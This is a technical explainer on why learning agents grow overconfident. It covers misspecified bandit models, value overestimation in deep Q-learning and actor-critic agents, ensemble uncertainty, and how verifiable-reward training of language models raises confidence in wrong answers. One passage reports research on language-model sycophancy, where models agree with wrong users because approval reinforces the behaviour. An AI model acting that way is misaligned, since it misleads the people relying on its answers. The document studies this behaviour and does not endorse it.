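With this noise, the KL divergence is half the squared gap between the predicted and true averages. On arm 1, V is off by 0.4 and G by 0.6, so each pull adds (0.6² − 0.4²)/2 = 0.10 to the log-odds for V on average. On arm 2, V is off by 0.9 and G by only 0.1, so each pull lowers them by 0.40 on average. An agent that favours V mostly plays arm 1 and one that favours G mostly plays arm 2, so in both cases the rewards tend to support what the agent already favours.

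If the agent starts at even odds, 100 pulls of arm 1 raise the log-odds of V to 10 on average, which makes the agent more than 99.9% sure of V. Runs still vary widely, because the standard deviation is also 10. After 1,000 pulls, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is only 32. The agent is then certain of a false model and keeps playing the worse arm, earning 0.6 per round instead of 0.9.

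Early luck decides which model the agent becomes certain of. If the agent gives V a probability of p, it plays arm 1 with probability p, so the log-odds of V change on average by 0.10p − 0.40(1 − p). This is negative when p is below 80%, so an undecided agent tends to move towards G, but a few lucky rewards can push it towards V. Approximating the log-odds by a continuous random walk, about one in six runs that start from even odds end in certainty about V. Starting from a 99% belief in V raises that share to roughly 60%. The other runs end in certainty about G, which is also false but leads the agent to play the better arm.

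The agent that is certain of V has the evidence to discover its mistake. After 100 pulls of arm 1, the average reward is about 0.6 with a standard error of 0.1, which is four standard errors below V's prediction of 1. Under Bayes' rule, the agent still remains certain of V, because G fits those rewards even worse.

### Three regimes

When the two models recommend different arms, the outcome depends on whether each arm's rewards favour V or G on average. Dai and colleagues prove that there are three regimes. The examples here use the same V and G but different true rewards.

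| Regime | True averages (arm 1, arm 2) | Change in log-odds for V (arm 1, arm 2) | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.6, 0.9 | +0.10, −0.40 | Certain of V or of G, depending on luck |
| Uniform dominance | 0.6, 0.3 | +0.10, +0.20 | Certain of V |
| Self-defeating | 0.3, 0.2 | −0.20, +0.30 | Never settles |

Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever arm the agent plays, so the agent always becomes certain of it. In this example, acting on that model also leads the agent to the better arm, but a closer fit does not guarantee that. Suppose G predicted 5 for arm 2 and the true average was 2. V's prediction of 0 would still be closer, so the agent would become certain of V and earn 0.6 per round from arm 1 instead of an average of 2 from arm 2.

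In the self-defeating regime, each model loses support when the agent relies on it. An agent that favours V plays arm 1 and earns 0.3 on average, which is closer to G's prediction of 0 than to V's prediction of 1. As the agent moves towards G, it plays arm 2 more often and earns 0.2 on average, which is closer to V's prediction for that arm. The belief therefore keeps moving back from both extremes. Dai and colleagues prove that the belief has a stable long-run distribution over the whole range between 0 and 1, but never settles on a final value.

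The two effects cancel when arm 1 gets 60% of the pulls, so the agent plays the worse arm 40% of the time however long it learns. By the same random-walk approximation, it is still more than 95% sure of one model or the other in roughly three rounds out of ten. A single measurement could therefore find an agent that looks certain, although it will later be just as sure of the opposite.

Dai and colleagues apply this to a firm that must choose between a high and a low price without knowing whether demand is high or low. If the firm overestimates how strongly customers react to price, a high price sells better than expected and seems to confirm that demand is high, so the firm can settle on one price permanently. If it underestimates their reaction, a high price sells worse than expected and a low price sells better, so the firm can switch between the two forever, even though demand never changes.

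Dai (2025), in an earlier paper of the same title, simulated agents that assumed a smooth reward curve with a single peak. The true curve had a dip exactly where the peak should have been. The agents' parameter estimates did not settle on one point, and their regret per round levelled off instead of falling towards zero.

A lasting balance among all the models becomes rare as their number grows. Dai and colleagues show that if the average changes in log-odds are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that a balance among m models is possible is 2^(1−m), or 1 in 512 for ten models. Belief then usually narrows to one or a few models.

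### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of the states in which such an agent can settle. A policy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given the agent's belief, and if that belief includes only the hypotheses closest to the truth on the data the policy produces. In the self-confirming example, "always play arm 1, certain of V" and "always play arm 2, certain of G" both meet these conditions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

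The belief can be wrong even if the agent never stops experimenting. In one example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the true revenues are 68 and 20. The seller assumes that demand falls along a straight line, but the lines it considers are all too flat to pass through both points. If it always charged 2, the best-fitting line would predict a revenue of 100 at the higher price. If it always charged 10, the lines that fit would predict much more revenue at the lower price.

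In the only equilibrium, the seller charges a price of 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and a price of 10 in the other. Its best-fitting line implies that both prices bring in about 67, so it still believes the two prices are equally good even though it keeps seeing sales at both.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related concept to language models. In their account of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), the model cannot distinguish approval from accuracy, so the approval it earns by agreeing supports the belief that led it to agree. They report that the behaviour of six model families matched the patterns the theory predicts. This evidence is indirect, because behaviour alone does not show what a model believes or rule out other causes. The feedback is more circular when a language model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, because the model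 then produces the evidence itself.

### Misdirected learning

A fixed false belief about one quantity can also distort what an agent learns about another. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who overestimate their own ability and have to learn about something else that affects their results, such as their team's talent.

In a simplified version of their model, a manager's ability is 5 and the team's talent is 10. Delegation should match talent, so the best level is also 10. Output is ability plus talent, minus half the gap between delegation and talent. The manager is certain that their own ability is 6.

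At the correct level of delegation, the manager expects an output of 16 and gets 15 on average. Since they never question their own ability, they conclude that the team is less talented than they thought. If they could not change the level of delegation, their estimate of the team's talent would settle at about 9.3. But they delegate less, which lowers output and makes the team look even worse. The process stops when the manager believes the talent is 8 and delegates accordingly. Expected output is then 6 + 8 = 14, and actual output is 5 + 10 − 1 = 14.

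This false belief is harder to detect than certainty about V, because the manager's forecast of output is now correct on average. Heidhues and colleagues prove that such beliefs converge to a single point and pass a test that compares the errors the agent infers with the errors it should expect.

They also find that the belief ends up further from the truth when mistakes do more damage. If the penalty in the example is k times the gap, the error in estimated talent is the overestimate of ability divided by (1 − k). With k = 0.5 the error is 2, and with k = 0.9 it is 10. Underestimating one's ability is much less harmful. A manager who believes their ability is 4 is pleasantly surprised and delegates too much, but the resulting loss of output corrects some of their optimism. The error is then the underestimate divided by (1 + k), or about 0.7 when k is 0.5.

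### Beliefs that nobody tests

Sometimes the agent does consider the truth but never collects the evidence for it. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, illustrate this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into a river. Drowning counted as proof of guilt, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law rests on the superstition that the guilty are more likely to drown. Why did the lawmakers not claim instead that lightning strikes criminals, which would have required no trials?

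According to *Superstition and Rational Learning*, patient young people would soon have tested the claim about lightning by committing a few crimes, and would have learned that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else. To test the claim about the river, someone has to make a false accusation, which is possible only after a crime. Because the law deters crime, such opportunities are rare, and an accuser who took the risk could seldom use what they learned. Even patient, rational people may therefore never run the test.

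A wrong prior can stop exploration in a similar way. Suppose an agent knows that option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1, but the agent's prior for it is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Under Thompson sampling, the chance of trying B in a given round is about 1 in 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 1, it would be 31%. Even if the agent did try B once, a noise variance of 1 would mean that the trial raised its estimate for B by only about 0.01 on average.

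This prior still gives the truth a tiny probability, so the agent would eventually correct itself. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) point out that such a "grain of truth" helps little if the agent has only a few rounds. They prove that when average rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wrong prior lowers Thompson sampling's expected total reward over H rounds by at most 2H²ε, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and correct priors give to any event. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 of a possible 10 over ten rounds. Over 100 rounds the bound guarantees nothing, because it is 200 and the agent could earn at most 100.

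### What more exploration or more hypotheses can repair

Forced exploration helps when the problem is a lack of evidence. An agent that had to try option B regularly would eventually learn its value, even with the overconfident prior.

Exploration is less reliable when the hypotheses are wrong. In the example with V and G, suppose the agent must play arm 2 in a share q of rounds, even when it is sure of V. The log-odds for V then change by an average of 0.10(1 − q) − 0.40q = 0.10 − 0.50q each round. If q is 10%, the agent still becomes certain of V, but half as fast as it would without exploring. The belief reverses only if q is above 20%, so an agent that explores by picking either arm at random would have to do so in more than 40% of rounds. It would then become certain of G, which is also false. Unless it stopped exploring, it would keep losing reward by playing arm 1 in more than a fifth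 of rounds.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting overconfident participants experiment and gather new information did not help and sometimes made their beliefs worse.

Adding the true hypothesis, T, with averages of 0.6 and 0.9, fixes the V and G example. T fits better than V and G on both arms, so Thompson sampling ends up certain of T and plays arm 2. Adding other false hypotheses is not guaranteed to fix the problem. According to *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), even if an agent can switch to a competing model that fits better, overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence because overconfident beliefs reinforce themselves.

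An agent that doesn't explore can settle on a false hypothesis even when the true one is on its list. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study a greedy agent, which always plays the arm that is best under the hypothesis that currently fits best. They call a false hypothesis a decoy if it recommends a worse arm and predicts that arm's average reward correctly. In the example, a hypothesis D with averages of 0.6 and 0 would be a decoy. If D fits the early rewards best, the greedy agent may play arm 1 forever, because D and T make the same prediction for arm 1 and its rewards can't show which hypothesis is true.

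Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of hypotheses that includes the truth, the greedy agent is guaranteed to avoid such a trap only if the set contains no decoy. Thompson sampling escapes D because pulling arm 1 does not change the odds between D and T. The agent therefore still draws T from time to time, and when it does, it tries arm 2 and learns that D is wrong.

Another approach is to learn the hypotheses from data instead of writing them by hand. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, train a model to predict the next reward from earlier ones and from information such as a news headline. The agent uses this model to generate a possible sequence of future rewards for each option, then picks the option with the highest average reward.

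The whole sequence of rewards matters because the next reward alone does not reveal what the agent could learn. A fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. After seeing that toss, the agent can predict every later toss of the second coin, but its odds for the fair coin are still 50%. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's regret that loosens as the model's prediction error on such sequences grows. An agent that meets a kind of task its training data did not cover can therefore still be confidently wrong.

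## What do noise and change do to the value estimates of neural-network agents?

A bandit learner's reward depends only on the option it has just picked. In a video game or a maze, an action also determines which choices come next, so a good move may earn nothing until much later. A value-based agent therefore estimates the value of each action in each situation, or state. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that action onwards. The agent calculates some of these estimates from others, so an error in one can spread.

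The best-known method of this kind is Q-learning. Q(s, a) stands for the estimated value of action a in state s. When the action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the update is

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + K × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − old Q(s, a)]

This is the diner's update with a different target, the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 5 and γ is 0.9, the target is 5.5. With K = 0.1, an old estimate of 4 rises to 4.15. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

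### Why the best-looking action looks too good

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent estimates each by averaging 25 rewards with a standard deviation of 1. Each average has a standard error of 0.2 and is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the ten has an expected value of about 0.31. This overestimate, called maximisation bias, arises because the agent selects the action that happened to get the highest rewards.

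Because of the bias, the usual 95% range around the highest average misses the true value 22% of the time instead of 5%. The bias falls to 0.15 with 100 rewards per action and grows to 0.50 with 100 actions and 25 rewards each.

The limits of a neural network and changes in what it is estimating can cause overestimation, as noise does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if m actions have equal value, and their estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. For ten actions and a typical error of 0.2, that is at least about 0.07. Out-of-date estimates add to the bias because some are too high, and taking the maximum favours those.

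Bootstrapping carries the error to earlier states. If a state X leads without reward to the state with the ten worthless actions, and γ is 0.95, the agent values X at 0.95 × 0.31 = 0.29. If X instead offers a choice among ten such states, the agent in effect takes the highest of 100 estimates and values X at 0.48.

The error can grow much larger when actions lead back to the same state. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) simulated a roulette table with 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option of walking away, which is worth $0. An average bet loses about $0.05. With γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 trials. An early win on a single number makes that bet look worth about $35, and since every bet leads back to the same table, the update passes 95% of the highest estimate on to the others.

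This error is hard to detect from the agent's value estimates and prediction errors. The estimates are nearly the same for all the bets, and the prediction errors are fairly small. For a bet valued at $22.65, the average target is 0.95 × 22.67 − 0.05 = $21.48. The average prediction error is therefore about $1.17, although the agent overestimates the bet by $22.70. The result of a single-number bet varies by several dollars from spin to spin, which makes a $1.17 error hard to notice. The learning rate has become so small that the bets would still be valued at about $20 after ten times as many trials.

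*ADDQ* (2025) points out that adding the same amount to every value would not change the agent's choices. Overestimation does harm when it is greater for some actions than for others. At the roulette table, the value of walking away is exact because it doesn't depend on any later estimate, while the values of the bets are too high, so the agent keeps betting. Van Hasselt distinguishes this from the deliberate optimism that some agents use to explore. That optimism fades as an action becomes familiar, but Q-learning still overvalues bets that it has tried 100,000 times.

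### Double Q-learning and what it left unsolved

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. One set selects the next action that looks best, and the other estimates its value. In the example with ten worthless actions, the luck that made an action look best in one set doesn't affect the other, so the second set's estimate averages the correct value of 0. The method can underestimate when actions differ in value. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the agent selects the wrong one 10% of the time, the estimate averages 0.9 instead of 1.

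Double Q-learning came close to the true values in roulette much sooner than Q-learning did. But an agent that makes better choices doesn't necessarily have more accurate value estimates. In a small grid world with noisy rewards, Double Q-learning earned far more per step than Q-learning, but its estimate for the starting position was not much closer to the true value after 10,000 steps.

A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate values, which lets it play video games from the images on the screen. It trains on a replay memory of past moves and calculates its targets with a target network, a copy of the main network that it refreshes only at intervals. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates with the returns it achieved, and found that DQN overestimated them in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its value estimates rose.

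Double DQN selects the next action with the main network and values it with the target network. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, and the score on Asterix rose from 70% to 180%. Overestimation was not always harmful, as DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns. These experiments measured the accuracy of the values and the quality of play, but not confidence, since DQN gives a single number for each action without a range around it.

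Later work found that Double DQN had only partly solved the overestimation problem. Its two networks make similar errors because one is an older copy of the other. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions that supply each other's targets, and varied how much of the network the two functions shared. They measured overestimation as the average predicted value minus the average return the agent then achieved.

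| Method | What the two value functions share | Predicted values compared with achieved returns | Overall score relative to Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | One is an older copy of the other | Too high in 56 of 57 games | – |
| Deep Double Q-learning | All layers except the output | Usually too high, but by less than Double DQN's in 42 games | +31% |
| Partly shared version | The early, image-processing layers | Lower, and often too low | +32% |
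| Separate networks | No layers | Lowest, and often too low | +23% |

Giving each value function its own replay memory reduced overestimation further but substantially lowered the scores of the version with separate networks. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve play. Sharing makes the value functions' errors more similar, but it can also help the networks learn useful features of the game.

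The same bias affects actor-critic agents, which pair a policy network (the actor) with a network that estimates values (the critic). These agents often control robots, whose movements vary continuously. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) that Double DQN's remedy helped these agents little, because the policy changes so slowly that the current and target networks remain nearly identical. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target. If both estimates are unbiased, with independent errors of typical size 0.2, the lower one is on average 0.11 too low.

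Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimated values, so an underestimate is less likely to spread. However, *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) aims to correct the underestimation that TD3's two critics introduce.

### What the agent doesn't know, and what nobody could predict

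To judge how far to trust a value estimate, an agent needs to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes and remains however much the agent learns. For the bandit learner with a bell curve, the variance P measures epistemic uncertainty and the noise variance s measures aleatoric uncertainty.

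*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin to illustrate the difference between uncertainty about an outcome and uncertainty about its probability. After 100 heads and 100 tails, an agent can be fairly sure that the chance of heads is close to 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, but the next toss is just as unpredictable as before. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates how likely each possible return is, so for this coin it would learn that heads and tails are equally likely. These probabilities do not show how well the agent knows the odds.

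More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it covers the relevant actions. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an operator deciding when to replace a machine that is wearing out. If a cautious operator always replaces it early, even a very large record will contain little about running a badly worn machine. An agent that learns only from the record cannot experiment to fill this gap.

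### When an ensemble agrees on an error

An ensemble of value networks is a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the ensemble as a range of statistically plausible values. The agent can approximate Thompson sampling by choosing one network at random and following it for a while.

Disagreement between the networks reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose each network's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a separate part with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ten networks will differ from one another by about 0.1, while their average is typically off by 0.4. Using 1,000 networks would not help, because averaging removes only the separate part.

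Shared data can cause such an error, and so can a shared architecture, if it makes the networks generalise in similar ways. Osband and colleagues note that an ensemble that has never seen a reward may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in states the agent has never visited. Nothing then prompts the agent to explore those states. They propose adding a different fixed random function to each network's output. The networks' predictions can still learn to match where there is data, but are likely to differ elsewhere.

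Shared targets are another cause. TD3 trains both critics towards the same number, so if that number is 9 and the true value is 5, both learn to predict 9. Many methods also subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the shared target as a safety margin. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that, for very wide neural networks, this margin can raise the estimate instead of lowering it. This can happen because a network that generalises from one state to another can give some states a negative weight. If it combines margins of 0.3 and 0.4 with weights of +1 and −1, the total margin is −0.1, and subtracting it raises the estimate.

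They also ran 1,000 small random simulations and excluded those in which the calculation might not converge. In 221 of the remaining runs, the estimate that was meant to be cautious included a bonus. If each network calculates its own targets, the agent can measure the networks' disagreement after the values have spread between states. Because a standard deviation is never negative, the margin then cannot become a bonus, although the networks may still share other errors.

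Networks can also become more alike during training. In *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) trained an agent with two value networks on a simple game called Catcher and compared the networks' internal activity every 500 episodes. The networks were most alike at episodes 1,000 and 3,000, when returns were lowest, and less alike at episodes 500 and 2,000, when returns were higher.

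This correlation comes from one training run and relates similarity to returns, not calibration. Similarity is also not always a bad sign. In a simpler test by Sheikh and Bölöni, two networks that had learned the same sine wave gave outputs that were 98% similar, presumably because both had learned it well.

Stronger evidence comes from their attempts to keep the networks different by adding a term to the training objective that penalises similarity between them. The best penalised versions earned at least twice the return of the other methods on one game and at least 50% more than the unpenalised versions on another. But Sheikh and Bölöni chose these versions from five penalties at several strengths, with five runs of each, so maximisation bias probably inflates the reported gains.

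### Does uncertainty shrink with experience?

A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent gathers relevant data, but some popular measures do not. One of these is the variation in a network's outputs when dropout switches off random parts of it. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves this variation unchanged, so it is the same whether the agent has made each observation once or a thousand times.

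They also show how uncertainty can disappear too soon. Suppose one state always leads to another without reward, and the agent believes that the second state is worth 5, give or take 2. Ignoring discounting, the first state should have the same value and the same uncertainty. But if the agent fits a bell curve for the first state by minimising its squared distance from independent draws of the second state's value, the best fit is exactly 5 with no uncertainty, because any spread in the prediction would add to the squared error.

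Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, tested four methods of estimating uncertainty on DQN agents in three simple control tasks. Epistemic uncertainty fell during training only with PostNet, which estimates how much training data lies near each state. With the other three methods, including dropout and ensembles, it rose or did not settle, even though the agents learned about equally fast with all four. Dropout and ensembles were also poor at distinguishing familiar states from pure noise.

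Charpentier and colleagues measured both uncertainty and reward, which most of the other experiments here did not. But they rescaled each method's uncertainty to between 0 and 1, so the results show whether it rose or fell but not whether it matched the size of the agent's errors. A fall in uncertainty does not prove good calibration, since the averaging agent's uncertainty fell while its estimate of a drifting mean grew worse. A rise may be reasonable if the agent has reached unfamiliar states.

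An agent that has learned a model of its environment can also check its value estimates against one another. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) calculate the value of a state directly, and again after simulating one, two or more steps ahead. If the model and the values are both correct, the estimates agree, so disagreement signals an error. A wrong model and wrong values can also produce matching estimates, so agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are correct.

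### Targets that move because the agent improves

A value-based agent faces change even when its environment stays the same. The value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the target changes as the policy improves. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward but leads to a position where the agent's best known option is worth 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target for that action is 1.8. If the agent then discovers an option worth 6, the target rises to 5.4. An agent that has averaged 100 targets of 1.8 would need another 100 targets of 5.4 to raise its estimate to 3.6.

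Target networks make this easier by holding the targets fixed for a while. Nagarajan and colleagues refreshed theirs every 7,500 training updates, or 60,000 game steps for their own method. Each refresh effectively gives the network a new prediction problem, and the targets go out of date between refreshes. Doing twice as many training updates on the same amount of play lowered the scores. They attribute this to the policy changing more between moves, which leaves fewer examples of each version of it in the replay memory.

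Training many times on the same data can also lead to overfitting, where a network fits its training data well but predicts poorly elsewhere. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes a way to check for this by measuring the critic's error on experience kept out of training. But if the check uses the agent's own estimates as targets, it can miss much of an error that those estimates share, as the roulette example shows.

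### When the agent can't learn from a change, or never sees it

After long training, a network may lose some of its ability to learn new things, which is called plasticity loss. This can happen, for example, in a network whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for everything the agent encounters, its output stays at zero and ordinary training no longer changes the weights feeding into it. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* reports that no single mechanism explains plasticity loss, and that resetting all of an agent's networks greatly improved its ability to learn. This evidence is about performance, so it does not establish whether the agents were overconfident before the reset.

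Plasticity loss could make an agent confident in a wrong value estimate. Suppose every network in an ensemble values an action at 10, and the action's true value then falls to 4. If the networks can no longer adapt, they may all keep predicting about 10, so their disagreement, which the agent uses to measure its uncertainty, stays low. The agent could still detect the problem by comparing its predictions with the returns it receives.

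A policy with near-zero entropy has a different problem, because it may never collect evidence that the rewards have changed. Suppose a policy chooses option A 99.99% of the time, an entropy of about 0.001, and option B then becomes better. The policy has only a 9.5% chance of trying B at least once in its next 1,000 choices. Learning is also slow on average. If a policy learns by raising the probability of rewarded actions, its expected update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing B. This is about 2,500 times smaller at p = 0.0001 than at p = 0.5.

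One safeguard is to make agents take some random actions. Nagarajan and colleagues' agents had 18 actions and eventually acted at random 1% of the time, so they tried each neglected action about once in 1,800 steps. That may be enough to notice a change in one action's reward. But if an improvement requires three particular neglected actions in a row, the chance of taking them from a given starting point is about one in six billion.

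Another safeguard, which Chenreddy and Delage describe as part of an algorithm called soft actor-critic, adds an entropy bonus to the reward. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0, and the bonus is 0.5 times the entropy, the best policy chooses B about 12% of the time. If the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy, it chooses B about once in 22,000 times. The bonus keeps the agent's choices varied, but it does not make its value estimates or its confidence in them more accurate.

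## Why does rewarding only right answers raise a language model's confidence in wrong ones?

Noise, drift and false hypotheses can all make an agent overconfident, but a language model can also become more confident in its wrong answers when its rewards contain no errors. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, so a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a hesitant one. Training also tends to make likely answers even likelier, and this seems to carry over to questions the model gets wrong.

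Mathematics problems with known answers provide a nearly error-free reward. Ma and colleagues used such problems in the GRPO run that raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 27.5% to 42.5% and its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 1 after training, the wrong ones would need to average about 0.97 to bring the overall average to 0.98, compared with an average of about 0.88 for all answers before training.

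The results below are averages over five mathematics tests, with PCE as the measure of overconfidence alone.

| Readout | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

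When confidence was measured by token probabilities, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened where the model was already overconfident, although ECE fell because accuracy rose. When the model stated its confidence, even PCE fell. AUROC fell on both measures, and after training the stated percentages hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. On three programming tests, however, GRPO raised both PCE and AUROC.

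The size of the PCE figures is hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues define PCE as a part of ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, yet they report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248 after training. They may have calculated the two differently.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares the probabilities Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives its right and wrong answers before and after GRPO training. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities per token than wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the difference. Adding an entropy penalty to the objective strengthened both effects, while an entropy bonus weakened them, and a larger bonus weakened them more. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model with lower entropy must on average give its own tokens higher probabilities. Lower entropy does not by itself imply the narrower difference between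 right and wrong answers, which is the more worrying result.

### Why guessing costs nothing

Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 on average, and admitting that it doesn't know earns 0. The guess earns the same average reward if the model adds that it is 99% sure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* points out more generally that the RLVR reward doesn't depend on confidence, so nothing in the objective makes a model less confident in a wrong answer.

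When GRPO scores a group of eight answers containing two lucky guesses, five wrong guesses and one admission of ignorance, each lucky guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six answers gets −0.58. Training therefore discourages admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly, even when the wrong answer claims 99% confidence. Avoiding this requires a reward that takes confidence into account, as calibration rewards do.

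### How entropy falls when likely answers are right

Free guessing explains why a model has no reason to hold back, but not why the probabilities of its answers should rise. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall in entropy to a covariance. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, A)

Here η is the step size, p is the current probability of each possible action, and A is that action's advantage. When more probable actions tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

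Suppose a model gives answer X with a probability of 70% and answer Y with 30%. If X is right, the average reward is 0.7, so X has an advantage of 0.3 and Y of −0.7 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The covariance is

0.7 × 0.3 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × (−0.7) × log 0.3 = 0.178

With a step size of 0.1, entropy falls by about 0.018, from 0.611 to 0.593. If Y is right instead, the covariance is −0.178 and entropy rises by the same amount. It keeps rising until the two answers are equally likely and falls after that.

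Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. *ENVS* (2026) reports that they observed this with four algorithms, including GRPO. The likely reason is that a capable model's most probable answers are usually its best ones. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that entropy will fall for this reason when a model's probabilities already match the rewards well. A good starting model is therefore prone to losing the spread in its answers.

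The formula is an approximation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that it leaves out higher-order terms and clipping. Clipping is GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. The limit is usually 20% in either direction, so one update can raise a common token from 60% to 72%, but a rare one only from 1% to 1.2%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that increasing the upper limit to 28% prevented the collapse and raised entropy.

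Entropy still fell when the experimenters removed clipping, so clipping is only part of the cause. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that correct rewards reduce entropy on their own. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding contributes too. Common training programs round log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes the measured increases in tokens' probabilities slightly too large on average. Tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early, and rare tokens have less chance to become more probable.

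*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) finds that updates with negative advantages, which penalise wrong answers, tend to raise entropy. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that these updates also push probability towards the top candidate. Both can happen, depending on which token the update penalises. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If a penalty halves the last probability and the other two keep their proportions, they rise to about 63% and 32%, and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.80. A penalty on the 60% token would initially make the probabilities more even.

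So far, this explains why a model becomes more certain when its most likely answer is right. Its certainty can also grow on other questions because the same weights produce all of its answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that training on mathematics also lowered entropy on prompts from other domains, though by less. If a model always gets a question wrong, the rewards can't correct it there, but training on other questions can still make it more certain of a wrong answer.

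Ma and colleagues add that a model's probabilities change smoothly with its input, even where correctness changes abruptly. Changing one number in a problem may leave the model nearly certain of an answer that is now wrong. This is a plausible explanation of how certainty spreads, but they did not test it separately.

A model can also become more accurate without losing entropy. Cui and colleagues fitted performance to the equation b − a × e^H, where H is the entropy and a and b are constants. If this equation held generally, a model could improve only by losing entropy, and its performance could not exceed b − a. But in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a model whose entropy was kept near its original level reached higher AIME accuracy than one trained without this control. One of Cui and colleagues' own remedies also raised a 32-billion-parameter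 model's average score from 45.8 to 52.2 while keeping its entropy much higher, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation of a training library.

### Does the objective itself demand a single answer?

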